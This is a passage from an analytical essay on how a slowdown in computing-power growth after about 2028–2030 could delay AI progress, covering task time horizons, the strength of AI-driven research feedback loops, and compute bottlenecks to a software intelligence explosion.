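On the linear model, ability follows the logarithm of effective compute, so progress falls to 30% of its former pace. How much this matters depends on how far AI still has to go when the slowdown begins. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 is about ten points short of the rough estimate of human level. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, AI would close that gap in less than a year, years before the slowdown. If human level is at 250 instead of 184, the index reaches 230 in late 2030 and then takes almost five years to cover the last 20 points, instead of a year and a half.

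Nesov expects something like this, with progress slowing but never reaching a plateau. He adds that frequent small releases already make it hard to notice how much AI has improved over two or three years. At a third of the pace, many people would probably mistake an input stall for a stall in AI's abilities.

If AI is missing an idea, as McCarthy believed, computing power has no direct effect on when someone finds it. A forecaster who gives researchers a 5% chance of finding it each year would keep that estimate after the slowdown. The conclusion "by 2030 or much later" follows only if ideas come from experiments that need ever more computing power, or from a workforce that can't keep doubling. Patel combines the two views. He thinks AI mainly lacks continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. He gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032,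 two years after he expects growth in computing power to run out. He also expects companies to release a crude version first, so there should be some warning before the full advance.

### How much later would long tasks arrive?

The most direct forecast of a slowdown's effects comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as growing computing power for experiments allows. Because horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model gives a simple rule:

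future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If computing power grows half as fast, horizons that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes this, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

In OpenAI's own projections, computing power keeps to its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Under the rule, AI would then reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If each increase in computing power also brings less improvement than the one before, even one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

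Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing large and small versions of two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

Events since then have made the delays look too long. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% success around September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. At 80% success, the best horizon was about four hours in early 2026. Reaching a month would take more than five further doublings, which would happen by late 2027 at the current pace or 2029 at the old one. The rule has also failed once already, because horizons now grow about twice as fast as they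 did over 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's computing power has kept growing about fourfold a year. Something besides computing power must have sped them up.

### Can AI research replace the lost growth?

AI's contribution to AI research is the main reason to doubt that progress will slow if growth in computing power does. METR credited that contribution with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

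Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this effect would have to be. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three responses:

strength = (algorithms' response to research effort) × (research effort's response to AI ability) × (AI ability's response to algorithms)

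Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of the responses is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when staff and computing power stop growing. If it is below 1, progress fades unless those inputs grow. They find that the product reaches 1 when each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

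That puts the strength at 9/15, or 0.6. If the responses stay constant, a loop of strength s multiplies the progress that outside inputs would produce by:

1 / (1 − s)

At a strength of 0.6, the loop makes progress 2.5 times as fast, but if growth in the outside inputs falls to 30% of its old rate, so does progress. Keeping up the old pace would take a strength of 0.88, which corresponds to a gain of about 13% per point. AI research could therefore make up for a slowdown this severe without reaching a self-sustaining acceleration.

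The calculation assumes that slower growth in computing power would not weaken the loop itself, and researchers disagree about that. AI researchers can propose more experiments, but those experiments still need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. Dylan Patel says in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pretrain Mythos, when it had several gigawatts.

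Suppose a company suddenly has ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips. If researchers can fully replace chips, and researchers and chips each supplied half of the research effort before, total effort rises 5.5-fold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, total effort doesn't rise at all. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to determine which case is closer to the truth. In its first model, researchers and computing power were strong substitutes. When the model accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading systems, they could hardly replace each other. The data on wages and research computing were limited, and the paper describes its findings as inconclusive.

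Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, treats the need for experiments as one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion, but concludes there is a good chance this need would not prevent one. More recent theory has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from people, but deliberately leaves out limits on computing for training and experiments.

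Even a strong feedback loop could slow down. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some kinds of research more than others, particularly where results are easy to check. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half only halves the total. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow. Nesov describes a similar outcome in which AI systems build their own successors in the early 2030s without setting off an intelligence explosion, because they learn important things only when a new model comes out, and each new model takes a long time to make.

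The speed-up at Anthropic happened while the company's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, so it shows only that AI speeds up research when chips are increasingly plentiful. The question that matters after 2030 is whether AI could do the same with a nearly fixed supply, and no company has yet had to find out. More capable AI also speeds up progress by earning more revenue, which buys more chips. This has clearly happened in 2026, but it is limited by the same shortages of machines, memory and power.

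### Slower inputs and the difficulty of the problem

An input stall delays the expected date of human-level AI without changing the estimate of how much computation it needs. In the example, the forecaster has five orders of magnitude left when growth slows, and the threshold is still equally likely to lie in any of them. If effective compute stopped growing for three years and then returned to its old pace, the hazard rate would return to 20% and the median wait to 2.5 years, so the median date would be three years later than it was before the stall.

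A forecaster who counts years instead of computation will misread a lack of success. At the old pace, five more years would have covered the remaining five orders of magnitude, so five years without success would have pointed to a dead end. At 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, five years cover only 1.5 of them. Concluding from five years of failure at this slower pace that AI is far harder than expected would repeat the mistake that was easy to make during the freeze at 1 MIPS.

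The cause of the slowdown can still be evidence about how hard AI is to build. If a shortage of lithography mirrors or a ban on new data centres holds growth back, a forecaster has no reason to think AI is harder to build. But if companies stop buying chips because larger training runs no longer produce better systems, a stall in ability caused the slowdown, and the forecaster should raise the probability of a dead end.
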